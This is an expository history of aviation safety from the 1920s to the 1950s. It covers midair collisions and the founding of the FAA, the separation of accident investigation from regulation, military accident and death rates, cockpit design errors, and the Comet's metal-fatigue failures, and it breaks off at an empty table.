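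According to the FAA's account, none of the 80 midair collisions of 1950–55 was between two large transports, but the Civil Aeronautics Board lists two collisions between airliners in those years. Two four-engined DC-4s on training flights collided over Oakland in 1951, killing three crew members. Two smaller airliners on scheduled flights collided over Indiana in 1953, but nobody died.

### The Grand Canyon collision

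On 30 June 1956, TWA Flight 2, a Super Constellation with 70 people on board, left Los Angeles at 9:01 a.m. for Kansas City. United Flight 718, a DC-7 with 58 people on board, left at 9:04 for Chicago. Both crews had filed instrument flight plans, with TWA planning to fly at 19,000 feet and United at 21,000. Each flight followed a controlled airway at first, then left it for a more direct route, as the rules allowed. Their planned paths crossed near the Grand Canyon, 2,000 feet apart in height.

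At 9:21 the TWA crew asked to climb to 21,000 feet to avoid turbulence or, if that was impossible, to fly "1,000 on top", meaning at least 1,000 feet above the clouds. A Los Angeles controller checked with his counterpart in Salt Lake City, who replied that the TWA and United courses crossed and the two flights were "right together". The Los Angeles controller refused 21,000 feet and approved 1,000 on top. He also had the TWA crew told about the United flight, and they repeated the message back.

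The TWA aircraft then legally climbed to 21,000 feet, the altitude the controller had refused it on instruments. The crew had a visual clearance to fly 1,000 feet above the clouds ("1,000 on top"), and the cloud tops were at 20,000 feet.

Just before ten o'clock both crews reported that they were at 21,000 feet and expected to reach the "Painted Desert" at 10:31. The Salt Lake City controller had both reports by about 10:13. The Painted Desert was a long line on the map, so two flights could cross it at the same minute many miles apart. The controller did not warn either crew. At about 10:31 the DC-7's left wing struck the Constellation's tail and rear body. Both aircraft fell into the canyon, and all 128 people died.

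No controller was responsible for keeping the two aircraft apart. The TWA flight's new clearance put it under visual rules, and controllers separated only flights on instrument clearances. Even crews on instrument clearances had to watch for other traffic in clear air, because visual flights unknown to controllers might be nearby. Both aircraft had also left the controlled airways, outside which the CAA provided no traffic service. The CAA later explained that traffic information there would have been of little value because so many unknown aircraft could be in the area. The controller in Salt Lake City could have volunteered a warning, but no rule required one.

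The pilots therefore had to rely on sight to avoid each other. Two aircraft on a steady collision course can each appear motionless from the other's cockpit, which makes them hard to notice. Clouds rose to about 25,000 feet in places and may have hidden one aircraft from the other until the last moments. The investigators concluded that the pilots did not see each other in time, but could not determine why. They suggested that clouds or the limited view from the cockpits may have been to blame, or that the crews may have been busy with other duties or with showing passengers the canyon. They also listed the shortage of traffic information, which they attributed to inadequate facilities and too few controllers.

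The Eno Center for Transportation's *Federal Aviation Policy Under President Eisenhower* states that better air traffic control would almost certainly have prevented the accident. That is probably right, but better control did not require radar. The controller had both position reports for about 18 minutes, so a rule requiring him to pass them on might have been enough. Such a rule would have added work to an already understaffed system, and it would not have helped with aircraft that made no position reports.

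### From the collision to the Federal Aviation Act

The collision led to congressional hearings, and in August 1956 the civil and military sides settled their dispute with a common system that took its direction signals from the VOR and its distance signals from TACAN. The CAA's budget grew, but near-misses continued. Time reported a Board study that counted 452 of them in the last four months of 1956, or 3.7 a day, close to the pilots' earlier estimate of four.

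Curtis sent in his first recommendations in April 1957, and Eisenhower passed them to Congress on 11 April. By August a new Airways Modernization Board was working on a control system for civil and military aircraft. In May, Curtis's engineering team (Bassett, Alexander and colleagues, 1957) explained why small changes would not be enough. They expected total traffic to double by 1975 but thought the control system would need ten times its capacity, because most aircraft would by then fly under control. They also argued that aircraft flown by sight could not safely share airspace with aircraft that controllers were separating. Their plan reserved all airspace above a set height for controlled flights, with funnels of controlled airspace leading down to the airports.

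Speed made the change more urgent. Two jets flying head-on, each at 600 mph, close at 20 miles a minute. If the pilots first see each other three miles apart, they have nine seconds to recognise the danger and turn.

In his final report, also in May 1957, Curtis called for an independent Federal Aviation Agency to manage the airspace for both civil and military users. Eisenhower's staff planned to send Congress a bill in January 1959. On 21 April 1958, an Air Force fighter and a United DC-7 collided near Las Vegas, killing 49 people. On 20 May, a military training jet and a Capital Airlines Viscount collided over Maryland, killing 12. Members of Congress introduced bills for the new agency the next day, and Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act on 23 August.

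The Act gave the agency the CAA's duties, the Board's power to write safety rules, and sole responsibility for a common civil and military control system. The Board continued to investigate accidents. The plan for the agency existed before the 1958 collisions, but the collisions probably brought the law forward by at least several months.

The agency began work on 31 December 1958, when jet airliners were already crossing the Atlantic, and it still had to build most of the system Curtis had recommended. On 16 December 1960 a United DC-8 jet and a TWA Constellation collided over New York, killing all 128 people on board and six on the ground. This time controllers had cleared at least one of the two aircraft.

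## How did accident investigation become independent?

When the Civil Aeronautics Board investigated the Grand Canyon collision, it could list inadequate facilities and too few controllers among the possible reasons because another agency was responsible for both. Earlier American investigators had less freedom. From 1926 to 1938, the Commerce Department's Aeronautics Branch, which became the Bureau of Air Commerce in 1934, both regulated aviation and investigated accidents. It approved aircraft designs, licensed pilots, and built and ran the airways, so almost any crash could reflect badly on its own work. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 also told the department to promote flying as a business, and news of a crash's cause could scare off passengers.

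### Why the first regulator kept causes secret

The Act required the department to "investigate, record, and make public" the causes of civil accidents. Randy Johnson's *The "Rock"* (2000), a study of the press and accident policy, says that William MacCracken, the Branch's first head, published detailed reports at first. Pilots, manufacturers and airlines protested, and the Branch switched to half-yearly statistics, which gave a percentage for each type of cause but did not explain individual crashes.

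The policy came under attack after a Transcontinental Air Transport airliner crashed near Mount Taylor, New Mexico, on 3 September 1929. Senator Sam Bratton of New Mexico asked for the findings. The Secretary of Commerce would share them only in confidence, and Bratton refused. In October the Senate passed a resolution that forced the Commerce Department to disclose the causes of that crash and of another in Memphis.

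MacCracken and his successor, Clarence Young, had reasonable arguments for keeping crash findings secret. Witnesses spoke more freely in confidence. One crash baffled the inspector until a friend of the dead pilot admitted privately that the two had been drinking and the pilot was not quite sober when he took off. Officials who had to defend their findings in public might also record a cause as "unknown" to avoid blaming a dead man. The department could not compel testimony, and no law kept its reports out of court, although one did so for the Interstate Commerce Commission's reports on railway accidents. Young added that confidential findings had already led to changes, including a new course for aircraft on the New Mexico route.

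The department weakened its case by sharing findings selectively. The Secretary admitted to a Senate committee that he had told an airline the cause of its accident, and a senator asked why he had not told the families of the dead. In January 1930, an airliner crashed near Fairfax Airport in Kansas City, and the company's employees destroyed the wreckage overnight and threatened photographers. A Commerce Department inspector, whose duties included promoting flying, had given them permission to dismantle it. "We are trying to sell aviation to the public," he explained, and leaving wreckage for people to stare at had a bad effect.

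The Attorney General ruled in February 1930 that the statistics satisfied the law. The Senate disagreed and voted 42 to 23 in May to demand the causes of every accident since 1926. In August, Young told a convention that the department's position was "rapidly becoming untenable".

### The crash that killed Knute Rockne

On 31 March 1931 a TWA Fokker F-10A left Kansas City for Wichita. About 90 minutes later, people near Bazaar, Kansas, heard its engines above low cloud and then saw it dive into the ground, with part of a wing floating down after it. All eight people on board died, including Knute Rockne, the nationally famous football coach at the University of Notre Dame. The site was unguarded for hours, and souvenir collectors took pieces of the wreckage, according to the Rockne Society's *90 Years Later*.

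Under pressure for an explanation, the Branch broke with its policy and issued one on 3 April. It suggested that ice had come off a propeller hub and broken a blade, and that the vibration had torn off the wing. The evidence was that investigators could not find the propeller, but they then found it in the ground beneath where they had dug out the engine. On 8 April the Branch suggested instead that ice had disabled the instruments, and that the pilot had lost control in cloud and broken the wing by pulling out of a dive too sharply.

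Investigators eventually focused on the wing, which was made of laminated wood. Moisture may have got inside and weakened the glue, according to the Aviation Safety Network, an accident database. The Branch also ordered balance weights for the ailerons, the hinged surfaces that roll an aircraft, which suggests it suspected flutter, a vibration that can tear a wing apart. The Branch took the F-10A out of passenger service on 4 May. Most of the aircraft later returned to service, but airlines soon gave them up because the public had lost confidence in them and the Branch now required costly periodic inspections.

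The Branch blamed ice and the pilot in its first two explanations, and questioned the design, which it had certified, only in its third. An agency protecting itself might have given the explanations in that order, but so might honest investigators in a hurry, since the propeller was missing at first. Outsiders could not tell which was the case because the Branch was judging its own approval of the design.

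It is also unclear whether the Branch ever published a formal finding. Johnson treats the statement of 8 April as the official cause, while the Aviation Safety Network states that the Branch never made the probable cause public. Both could be right if the Branch issued press statements but never a formal report. The first press statement carried a warning that it was not an official finding.

On 19 June 1934, Congress amended the 1926 Act to require the department to publish a statement of probable cause after any accident that killed or seriously injured someone. The amendment also let the department call witnesses and demand documents at public hearings, and barred the use of its findings as evidence in lawsuits. This settled the dispute of 1930, because the public learned the causes and the department no longer had to fear that its reports would decide claims for damages.

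### The crash that killed Senator Cutting

After the amendment, the Bureau still investigated itself. The crash that killed Senator Bronson Cutting on 6 May 1935 was the first big test of the new rules, according to Time. Thirteen people were on board the TWA airliner. Five died and the other eight were seriously injured, according to the Bureau of Air Commerce's *Statement of probable cause concerning an Aircraft Accident*. The FAA chronology incorrectly puts the number on board at eight.

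Two Commerce Department officials inspected the site, heard 59 witnesses in Macon and Kansas City, and collected 907 pages of testimony. They found no record that the pilot had taken the medical examination due that February, and the co-pilot did not hold the rating for airline pilots. The Bureau blamed the weather forecast, the pilot and TWA's ground staff. But the Bureau also ran the radio beam that the pilot needed to find Kansas City. TWA's president, Jack Frye, later testified that the beam was off while the aircraft was flying through fog overhead, and that the accident might not have happened if it had been on.

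A Senate subcommittee under Royal Copeland of New York investigated for eight months and then held public hearings in 1936. Time magazine described five days of almost unanimous condemnation of the Bureau. One of the committee's investigators said the Bureau had economised dangerously and blamed more than 80 percent of crashes on the weather or the crew. Another had toured 9,000 miles of airway. At one weather station the observer was away, and his wife, who was in charge, told the investigator it looked cloudy from where she was sitting. Jay Mount, who had run airway maintenance in 1934, testified that lights meaning "danger" at one field meant "safety" at another. He said the Bureau fired him for telling the committee, and that its assistant director, Rex Martin, had threatened to have his character attacked. Martin jumped up and shouted that this was a lie.

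The Senate Commerce Committee's *Safety in the air* (1936), Copeland's 32-page preliminary report, dealt mostly with the Cutting crash and blamed the navigation aids. But the senators had lost a colleague, and their witnesses had interests too. Frye's airline stood to be blamed if the beam had worked, and Mount had lost his job. Since everyone who examined the crash had a stake in the answer, neither verdict on the beam deserves much confidence.

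According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Accident Investigation*, Congress concluded that the Bureau was reluctant to admit that its own rules and procedures might have contributed to accidents, and that it worked too closely with airlines and manufacturers to be objective. But the Bureau did not always protect itself. In January 1938 a new Lockheed 14H, which the Bureau had recently tested and approved, crashed near Bozeman, Montana, killing ten people. A board of three Bureau officials and a Montana commissioner cleared the pilot and pointed to a failure in the tail, Time reported.

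### A separate board for 22 months

President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Civil Aeronautics Act on 23 June 1938. The act mainly covered economic regulation, such as fares and routes, and members of Congress had introduced more than 30 bills on that subject since 1934. The dispute over the Cutting crash gave the effort some of its momentum, according to the FAA.

The Act replaced the Bureau with a Civil Aeronautics Authority in three parts. An Administrator promoted flying and ran the airways, and a five-member body, also called the Authority, wrote the safety rules. A three-member Air Safety Board investigated accidents, determined their probable causes and recommended ways to prevent others. The President could dismiss the Board's members only for cause. The Board was not completely separate, since it needed the five-member Authority's approval for its rules on reporting accidents, according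 to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*.

The United States had no independent accident investigator until the Air Safety Board began work on 22 August 1938, 12 years after MacCracken took office as the first regulator on 11 August 1926. Domestic airline traffic grew about 160-fold between 1927 and 1938, so independent investigation clearly lagged behind the growth of aviation.

Roosevelt abolished the board less than two years later. In *Statement on the Civil Aeronautics Authority Under the New Reorganization Plans* (1940), he complained of friction within it and called it "helpless" to prevent accidents from recurring, because it could not write rules or suspend licences. His plan gave its work to a new Civil Aeronautics Board that could do both. A group that Roosevelt mocked as a "lobby to save lives" campaigned against the plan, and the House voted it down. The plan still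 took effect, because both chambers had to reject it to stop it and the Senate backed it by 46 votes to 34. Under *Reorg Plan 4 1940* (1940), the new board was to "provide for the independent investigation of aircraft accidents".

The new board was independent of the agency that ran the airways, but not of the safety rule-makers, because the board now wrote the rules itself. The table shows who did each job.

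| Period | Promoted flying and ran the airways | Wrote the safety rules | Investigated accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1926 – August 1938 | Aeronautics Branch, later Bureau of Air Commerce | Aeronautics Branch, later Bureau of Air Commerce | Aeronautics Branch, later Bureau of Air Commerce |
| August 1938 – June 1940 | Administrator | Five-member Authority | Air Safety Board |
| July 1940 – 1958 | Civil Aeronautics Administration | Civil Aeronautics Board | Civil Aeronautics Board |
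| 1959 – March 1967 | Federal Aviation Agency | Federal Aviation Agency | Civil Aeronautics Board |
| From April 1967 | Federal Aviation Administration | Federal Aviation Administration | National Transportation Safety Board |

The National Transportation Safety Board started in 1967 inside the new transport department. Accident investigation became fully independent only when the board left the department after an act of 1974, 48 years after the Air Commerce Act.

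### Britain and the international rules

Britain had an official investigator 11 years before the United States did. In 1915 the Royal Flying Corps, the army's air service, appointed Captain George Cockburn as its inspector of accidents. He reported directly to the head of military aeronautics at the War Office, so squadrons and flying schools did not make the final judgment on their own crashes. After the war the inspector's office moved to the Air Ministry and covered civil accidents as well. The ministry also certified aircraft, which created a conflict of interest much like the American one.

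The British government went outside the ministry to investigate the most embarrassing accident of the period. The R101, an airship that the ministry had built and certified, crashed in France in October 1930, killing 48 people. Sir John Simon, a lawyer and politician, led a public inquiry. Specialists were still available for ordinary crashes, but the government had to decide each time whether an outsider was necessary.

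The Chicago Convention of 1944 dealt with crashes abroad. Under Article 26, if an aircraft from one member state crashes in another and someone dies or is seriously injured, the country where it crashed must open an inquiry. The country that registered the aircraft may send observers and must receive the findings. The International Civil Aviation Organization adopted detailed procedures in 1951, as Annex 13 to the convention. With foreign observers present, a country would find it harder to blame a foreign pilot when its own radio beacon had failed. But Article 26 did not require investigators to be independent of their own country's regulator, or governments to publish the report.

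### Did separation make flying safer?

Woolard (2026), in *Divided by Design*, an undergraduate history thesis at Drew University, argues that the creation of the FAA in 1958 and the National Transportation Safety Board in 1967 was the "necessary precondition" for sustained improvement in safety. Woolard accepts that better technology, more money and better training all helped, but argues that airlines under competitive pressure would have adopted improvements unevenly. A regulator could make them compulsory, and a separate investigator could trace a crash back to a company or to the regulator itself. Woolard also argues that the steepest falls in accident rates since 1950 closely match such reforms.

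Separating rule-making from accident investigation was not necessary for large gains in safety. Before the FAA was created in 1958, the death rate on American domestic airlines had already fallen roughly tenfold or more since the mid-1930s, whether measured per mile or per hour. The sharp drop in 1952 came while a single board both wrote the rules and investigated the crashes. The death rate per hour then stayed about level until 1964, so the FAA's arrival brought no quick change. Separation may have mattered more in later decades, after the easier improvements had been made, but a correlation would be weak evidence for that because jets and radar were spreading at the same time.

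Publishing the causes of crashes did not quickly make flying safer either. The death rate doubled in 1936, two years after the amendment. Five major crashes occurred the following December and January, which Time called the "grimmest two months" in American flying.

Supporters of separation have a better case in 1939 and 1940. The Air Safety Board existed for most of the 17 months in which domestic airlines had no passenger deaths. Time reported that airline pilots and operators blamed the series of crashes that followed on the board's abolition and the wider reorganisation. However, the last two months without a death came after the board was abolished. Time gave the period as 15 months, probably because it counted only up to the reorganisation on 30 June 1940.

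The timing fits other explanations just as well. The government finished a $7 million modernisation of the airways on 1 May 1939, five weeks after the last fatal crash before the run. By then every full-power radio range could send its beam and a weather report at the same time. The Civil Aeronautics Board concluded that the crash that ended the run happened because lightning had disabled the crew, which has no obvious connection to who investigated accidents.

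The separate board's best period was less safe than the 1950s. From January 1939 to June 1940, nine passengers died on domestic airlines in a little over a billion passenger-miles, or about 0.8 deaths per 100 million. The average for 1952–58, under the combined board, was 0.42.

Separation probably had a clearer effect on what investigators were willing to find. In November 1940 a United airliner crashed on Bountiful Peak, near Salt Lake City, killing all ten people on board. As in the Cutting crash, the question was whether the government's radio beam had worked. This time the investigators did not run the beam, and they had a recording of its signal, which showed that it had gone wrong about three hours before the crash. None of the four operators who were supposed to be monitoring it had noticed. The one at Salt Lake City discovered the fault an hour after the crash, and it took three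 more hours to warn other pilots by radio. The Civil Aeronautics Board published these findings in a 120-page report and named the faulty beam as the probable cause. The reorganisation four months earlier can't have caused the operators' ignorance of their equipment, but a board that had no part in running the airways could expose it.

The same board was less well placed to criticise its own rules. Those rules let two airliners fly at the same height over the Grand Canyon with only their pilots' eyesight to keep them apart. When the airliners collided, the board did not include the rules in its list of possible reasons.

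## Why did military flying stay so much more dangerous?

The Civil Aeronautics Board's safety rules did not cover the design or flying of military aircraft. The armed forces prioritized speed, range and load, and accepted that some crews would die in accidents. The military accident rate still fell greatly between 1921 and 1958, but it stayed far above the airlines' rate.

The table gives approximate major accident rates for the US Army's air service and, from 1947, its successor, the US Air Force. Major accidents include those that seriously damaged an aircraft as well as those that killed someone.

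| Period | Major accidents per 100,000 flying hours |
|---|---|
| 1921 | 470 |
| 1940 | 50 |
| 1947 | 44 |
| August–November 1952 | 30 |
| 1958 | 10 |

The 1952 rate is for full-time pilots only. It comes from an Air Force study, summarised by the Society of Actuaries in 1956, in which every 1,000 of these pilots flew 104,000 hours and had 31 accidents in four months. Categories and methods of calculation changed over the years, according to the Air Force History Program's *USAF Statistical Digest* page, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but a change of definition could hardly explain a fall of more than fortyfold.

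In 1947 the Air Force still had about 1,500 accidents, which destroyed some 500 aircraft and killed more than 500 airmen, according to StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2006). That year was one of the worst for American domestic airlines, and about 200 of their passengers died.

### Fifteen thousand deaths at home

The Army Air Forces grew from 152,125 people in 1941 to 2,372,292 in 1944, according to *Personnel, Training and Crews*. TIME's *Army & Navy* reported that in the first eight months of 1942 the accident rate per hour was slightly lower than the 1930–40 average, and the death rate was only slightly higher. Experienced airmen had expected accident rates to soar when new pilots rushed into fast aircraft. The magazine credited close command and careful safety education for the result.

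But in those eight months Army airmen flew almost twice as far as they had in the whole ten years, or about 30 times as far per month. Because the rate did not change, many more people died. The official count for the continental United States from December 1941 to August 1945 is 14,903 deaths in 52,651 accidents, or about 11 deaths a day. Mireles's *Fatal Army Air Forces Aviation Accidents in the United States, 1941-1945* (2024) counts more than 15,530 deaths in 6,350 fatal accidents over a slightly longer period. It also counts more than 7,100 aircraft lost at home, compared with about 4,500 lost in combat with Japanese air forces. Neither death total includes the Navy or accidents overseas.

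Learning to fly became more dangerous. TIME reported that 13 of every 1,000 Army student pilots died in training before the war and 20 of every 1,000 after it began. This increase did not show in the overall rate per hour because that rate averaged students with everyone else.

### What 27 deaths per 1,000 means over a career

From 1951 to 1954, 27.4 of every 1,000 Air Force fighter pilots died in flying accidents each year, according to the Society of Actuaries. The rate among insured airline pilots in 1952–55 was 1.5 per 1,000, about one-eighteenth as high.

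If a pilot's yearly chance of dying is *r*, the chance of surviving *n* years is

$$(1 - r)^n$$

The table shows the chance of dying for pilots who faced the same rate every year.

| Years of flying | Fighter pilot | Airline pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.15% |
| 5 | 13% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 24% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 43% | 3.0% |

Few pilots flew fighters for 20 years. About 73 percent of Air Force fighter pilots were under 30, according to the Society of Actuaries' *Report of the Committee on Aviation* (1960). A more typical career might be five years in fighters and then 15 in a desk job with enough flying to stay qualified. Pilots in such desk jobs died at a rate of 4.0 per 1,000 a year in 1951–54, so the chance of dying over all 20 years would have been about 18 percent.

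The gap between military and airline pilots' death rates was wider per hour than per year, because airline pilots flew several times as many hours a year. The table compares deaths per 100,000 hours, using figures from the Society of Actuaries' *Report of the Committee on Aviation* (1953).

| Pilots | 1951 | 1952 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force jet fighters | 14.5 | 12.2 |
| Air Force propeller fighters | 9.8 | 9.2 |
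| Air Force transports | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| First pilots, US scheduled airlines | 0.33 | 0.14 |

In 1951, an hour piloting a jet fighter was 44 times as dangerous as an hour piloting an airliner, and in 1952 it was 87 times as dangerous. The ratio varies a lot from year to year because the airline rates are based on few deaths.

### Fighters, rusty pilots and military transports

Much of the gap came from the aircraft and the way pilots flew them. An hour in a jet fighter was about ten times as dangerous as an hour in a transport in the same air force. Fighter pilots flew in close formation and practised combat near the limits of their aircraft. Their aircraft also usually had only one engine, and federal rules had restricted passenger airlines' use of single-engine aircraft since 1934.

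The Air Force quantified these differences in an index of accident exposure. An hour in clear daylight counted as 10 points in a fighter or jet bomber and 1 point in a C-47, the military version of the DC-3. An hour on instruments counted as 30 points in a fighter and 5 in a C-47, and each landing added 5 points for a fighter and 1 for a C-47. A one-hour flight in clear daylight with one landing therefore scored 15 in a fighter and 2 in a C-47.

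The index also showed that too little practice made flying more dangerous. Full-time pilots and pilots with desk jobs had almost the same number of accidents per hour in 1952, but the desk pilots did more of their flying in gentler aircraft. Measured against the accidents that the index predicted, their record was about 60 percent worse. Fighter accidents in late 1950 fit the same pattern. Pilots aged 25 to 29 had 96 accidents per 100,000 hours in fighters and pilots in their thirties had 136, probably because many of the older men flew fighters only occasionally. The youngest pilots, aged 21 to 24, had the highest rate, at 183.

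Military transport is the closest comparison with the airlines, because it carried passengers over long distances in similar aircraft. In 1947–52 the Military Air Transport Service lost 2.5 passengers per 100 million passenger-miles, against 1.3 on US scheduled airlines. In 1956–59 the figures were 2.4 and 0.5. The earlier military rate is based on only three crashes, but the military rate barely changed while the airlines' rate fell by more than half. Differences in aircraft can't explain much of this gap. The services flew to poorer airfields and on urgent missions, and had no paying customers who could switch to a safer carrier.

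### Changing to jets

Jet fighter pilots died about 50 percent more often per hour flown than propeller fighter pilots in 1951, and about a third more often in 1952. The annual death rate was 35.6 per 1,000 jet pilots and 22.5 per 1,000 propeller pilots. Jets were much faster, so the difference per mile was smaller.

Young pilots probably bore most of the extra risk. Among career Air Force pilots under 25, the death rate reached 44.6 per 1,000 in 1951, more than twice the 1947–52 average of 21.1. These rates exclude deaths from enemy action, but the Korean War had forced the Air Force to expand quickly, so the high rate can't be blamed on jets alone. The death rate among Navy students in advanced training rose from 3.6 per 1,000 in 1952 to 18.4 in 1954. The actuaries thought the growing share of jet flying in the course was a possible cause.

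Fighter units had largely finished converting to jets by 1954. The death rate then fell quickly.

| Year | Fighter pilot deaths per 1,000 a year |
|---|---|
| 1954 | 26.0 |
| 1956 | 18.7 |
| 1957 | 13.0 |
| 1958 | 14.0 |
| 1959 | 9.6 |

By 1959, a year of flying fighters, nearly all of them jets, was less than half as dangerous as a year of flying propeller fighters had been in 1951–52. Jets had gone through another of Lundberg's "learning periods", which lasted most of a decade.

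The actuaries reported the Navy's explanation for its improvement but gave none for the Air Force's. The Navy credited mainly its pilot training programmes, and to a lesser extent new ejection seats that worked at low level. In the year to June 1960 it had 1.94 accidents per 10,000 flying hours, a quarter fewer than the year before, and 43 percent fewer in carrier operations. Ejection seats save pilots but don't prevent crashes, so the fall in accidents must have had other causes. One was probably the angled flight deck, which the Navy fitted to its carriers during the 1950s. It allowed a jet that missed the arresting wires to take off again instead of hitting the aircraft parked ahead.

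The pattern by age supports the Navy's emphasis on training. Between 1956 and 1959 the death rate among its pilots under 25 fell from 25.2 to 8.2 per 1,000, while the rate for those aged 35 and over was 2.6 in both years. Reduced flying explains little of this decline, because average hours per pilot fell by only about 8 percent.

### The Model 299 and the checklist

On 30 October 1935 Boeing's Model 299, the prototype of the B-17 bomber, took off from Wright Field in Ohio for an Army trial. It climbed too steeply, stalled, crashed and burned. The Army's pilot, Major Ployer Hill, and Boeing's test pilot, Leslie Tower, died of their injuries. The crew had not released a lock that kept the tail's control surfaces from flapping in the wind while the aircraft was parked, so the pilot could not lower the nose. Investigators found no fault in the engines or structure.

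The Model 299 was the most capable aircraft in the competition. That August it had flown about 2,100 miles nonstop from Seattle in about nine hours. Boeing lost the main contract because of the crash, and the Army bought 133 twin-engined Douglas bombers instead. But the Army still wanted the Model 299's range and load, so it ordered 13 for service trials.

The crash had shown that a highly experienced pilot could forget a simple step in a complicated aircraft. Army pilots responded by writing short lists of what to check before takeoff, in flight, before landing and after landing, so that crews only had to remember to use the lists. In the form that later became standard, one pilot reads out each item and the other confirms it, so a mistake goes unnoticed only if both pilots miss it.

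The checklist may explain the good safety record of those first B-17s, as popular accounts claim, but hand-picked crews flew only a handful of aircraft, and nobody tried operating them without the list for comparison. A checklist also fails if a hurried crew skips a line. Designers can remove the danger itself, and current US airliner rules require a control lock either to release automatically when the pilot moves the controls or to give an unmistakable warning at the start of takeoff.

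### Fitts and Jones on "pilot error"

In 1947 Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, psychologists at the Army Air Forces' Aero Medical Laboratory, published a study of mistakes that accident investigators would usually have blamed on the pilot. They asked pilots, in interviews and in writing, to describe in detail an error in using a cockpit control that they had made or seen someone else make, and sorted the 460 accounts by type.

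| Type of error | Share of the 460 accounts |
|---|---|
| Using the wrong control | 50% |
| Setting a control wrongly | 18% |
| Forgetting to use a control | 18% |
| Moving a control the wrong way | 6% |
| Operating a control by accident | 5% |
| Being unable to reach a control | 3% |

Aircraft design explained many of the wrong choices. Each engine had levers for throttle, propeller and fuel mixture, but their order varied between aircraft. From left to right, it was throttle, propeller, mixture on the B-25 bomber; propeller, throttle, mixture on the C-47; and mixture, throttle, propeller on the C-82 transport. A pilot who moved from a B-25 to a C-47 and reached for the throttle by habit would pull the propeller lever. Pilots also confused the landing gear and wing flap levers, which often sat side by side and felt alike. A pilot who meant to raise the flaps after landing could retract the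 wheels instead.

In a companion study, Fitts and Jones analysed 270 errors in reading instruments. The largest group, 18 percent, involved dials whose pointers made more than one turn, above all the altimeter. It had three pointers, for hundreds, thousands and tens of thousands of feet, and a pilot who misread the smallest one could be wrong by 10,000 feet. Another 17 percent were reversals, such as reading a left bank as a right bank.

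The method could not measure how often pilots made these errors, because it collected only the ones that people remembered and chose to report. It also missed many fatal errors because the pilots had died. But Fitts and Jones did not need a rate for their main argument. Pilots of every level of experience reported the same kinds of mistake, so choosing better pilots or telling them to be careful would not be enough. They recommended arranging controls in a standard order, separating them, and making them feel different from one another. During the war another psychologist, Alphonse Chapanis, had already suggested fixing a small rubber wheel to the landing gear lever and a wedge to the flap lever.

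### What civil flying gained

The airlines got aircraft and engines that the armed forces had paid to develop. The four-engined Douglas DC-4 and Lockheed Constellation began as airliner designs, but both entered service as military transports during the war. The first Boeing 707s used a civil version of the Pratt & Whitney J57, the engine that powered the B-52 bomber on its first flight in 1952, six years before the 707 carried paying passengers. Military crews therefore bore much of the risk of the engine's early years. The airlines could not get everything this way, because a fighter's wings or cabin never had to last through as many flights as an airliner's.

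Airlines also adopted military methods, which cost far less than engines. One was the checklist, and American rules now require an approved one for every type of aircraft an airline flies. The rules for airliners also specify a wheel-shaped knob for the landing gear and a wing-shaped one for the flaps.

Other lessons took longer to apply. On 24 December 1958, a Bristol Britannia airliner on a test flight descended into the ground near Christchurch in southern England, killing nine of the twelve people on board. The crew had misread a three-pointer altimeter by 10,000 feet, a problem Fitts and Jones had described eleven years earlier.

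## Why did a certified jet airliner break up in flight?

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, broke up because the skin of its pressurised cabin cracked near window corners after about a thousand flights. De Havilland had pressurised a test cabin 18,000 times, but an earlier test had accidentally made that cabin more resistant to cracking than the ones in service.

De Havilland began designing the Comet in September 1946, after several years of experience with jet fighters. The state airline, British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), agreed to buy Comets in January 1947, two and a half years before the prototype flew. The first passenger service left London on 2 May 1952.

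### A cabin beyond earlier experience

The Comet had to cruise above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners, to carry a useful load over a useful distance. Its cabin held air at the pressure found at 8,000 feet. The difference between the pressure inside the cabin and outside it, which engineers call *P*, was 8.25 pounds per square inch, about 50 percent more than in other airliners. It pushed outwards on every square foot of skin with nearly 1,200 pounds of force.

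British rules required a cabin to withstand 1⅓*P* without permanent distortion and 2*P* without bursting. De Havilland designed the Comet's cabin for 2½*P* and tested sections of it to 2*P*, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955). The company believed a cabin that survived 2*P* undamaged would not crack from repeated flights at *P*. The Air Registration Board, which advised the minister on airworthiness certificates, agreed, and the Comet received its full certificate early in 1952.

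De Havilland had therefore done more than the specific pressure rules required. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a later engineering review, notes that a more general British rule required the chance of a disastrous failure under repeated loads to be extremely remote. But no rule yet specified how to test a cabin for such a failure.

### Metal fatigue

Fatigue is cracking under repeated loads that are each too small to break the metal. The closer each load comes to the breaking point, the fewer repetitions the metal survives. Steel can bear small enough loads indefinitely, but aluminium alloys generally can't, so an aluminium airframe has a limited life.

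A pressurised cabin goes through one cycle of loading on every flight, because its skin stretches as the aircraft climbs and relaxes as it descends. In a plain cylinder, the stress around the circumference is

$$\sigma = \frac{P r}{t}$$

where *r* is the radius and *t* the thickness of the skin. For a cylinder 10 feet across with a skin 0.03 inches thick, a pressure difference of 8.25 pounds per square inch produces a stress of 16,500 pounds per square inch. A window makes this worse, because the metal around the hole has to carry the force that the missing metal would have carried, and the stress is highest at tight corners.

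De Havilland calculated a stress of 28,000 pounds per square inch near the Comet's window corners, less than half the 65,000 at which the alloy broke. But this figure was an average over two or three inches of skin. The company did not calculate the peak stress at the edge, because it trusted tests more than any available method of calculation.

Engineers already knew that fatigue could destroy a wing. In August 1948 a Northwest Airlines Martin 2-0-2 lost part of a wing in a thunderstorm near Winona, Minnesota, and all 37 people on board died. The Civil Aeronautics Board found a fatigue crack in a fitting that held the wing together. In Nevil Shute's novel *No Highway*, published the same year, a scientist predicts that an airliner will crash from metal fatigue. The government's lawyer cited the novel when he opened the Comet inquiry, according to Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter*.

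By 1951 designers accepted that they had to test wings under repeated loads, and de Havilland tested the Comet's. Designers did not apply this to cabins until about mid-1952, probably because gusts load a wing many times on each flight, while pressure loads a cabin only once. The Air Registration Board proposed a 15,000-cycle test for cabins in June 1953, thirteen months after the Comet entered service.

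De Havilland responded by applying the working pressure 16,000 times to a front section of cabin that had already been through 2,000 cycles. The section finally cracked at a window corner in September 1953. The company wanted a life of 10,000 flights, and no Comet had made more than about 800 pressurised flights by that July, so it concluded that the cabin was safe.

### Three break-ups in less than a year

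| Date | Aircraft | Place | Height | Pressurised flights | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
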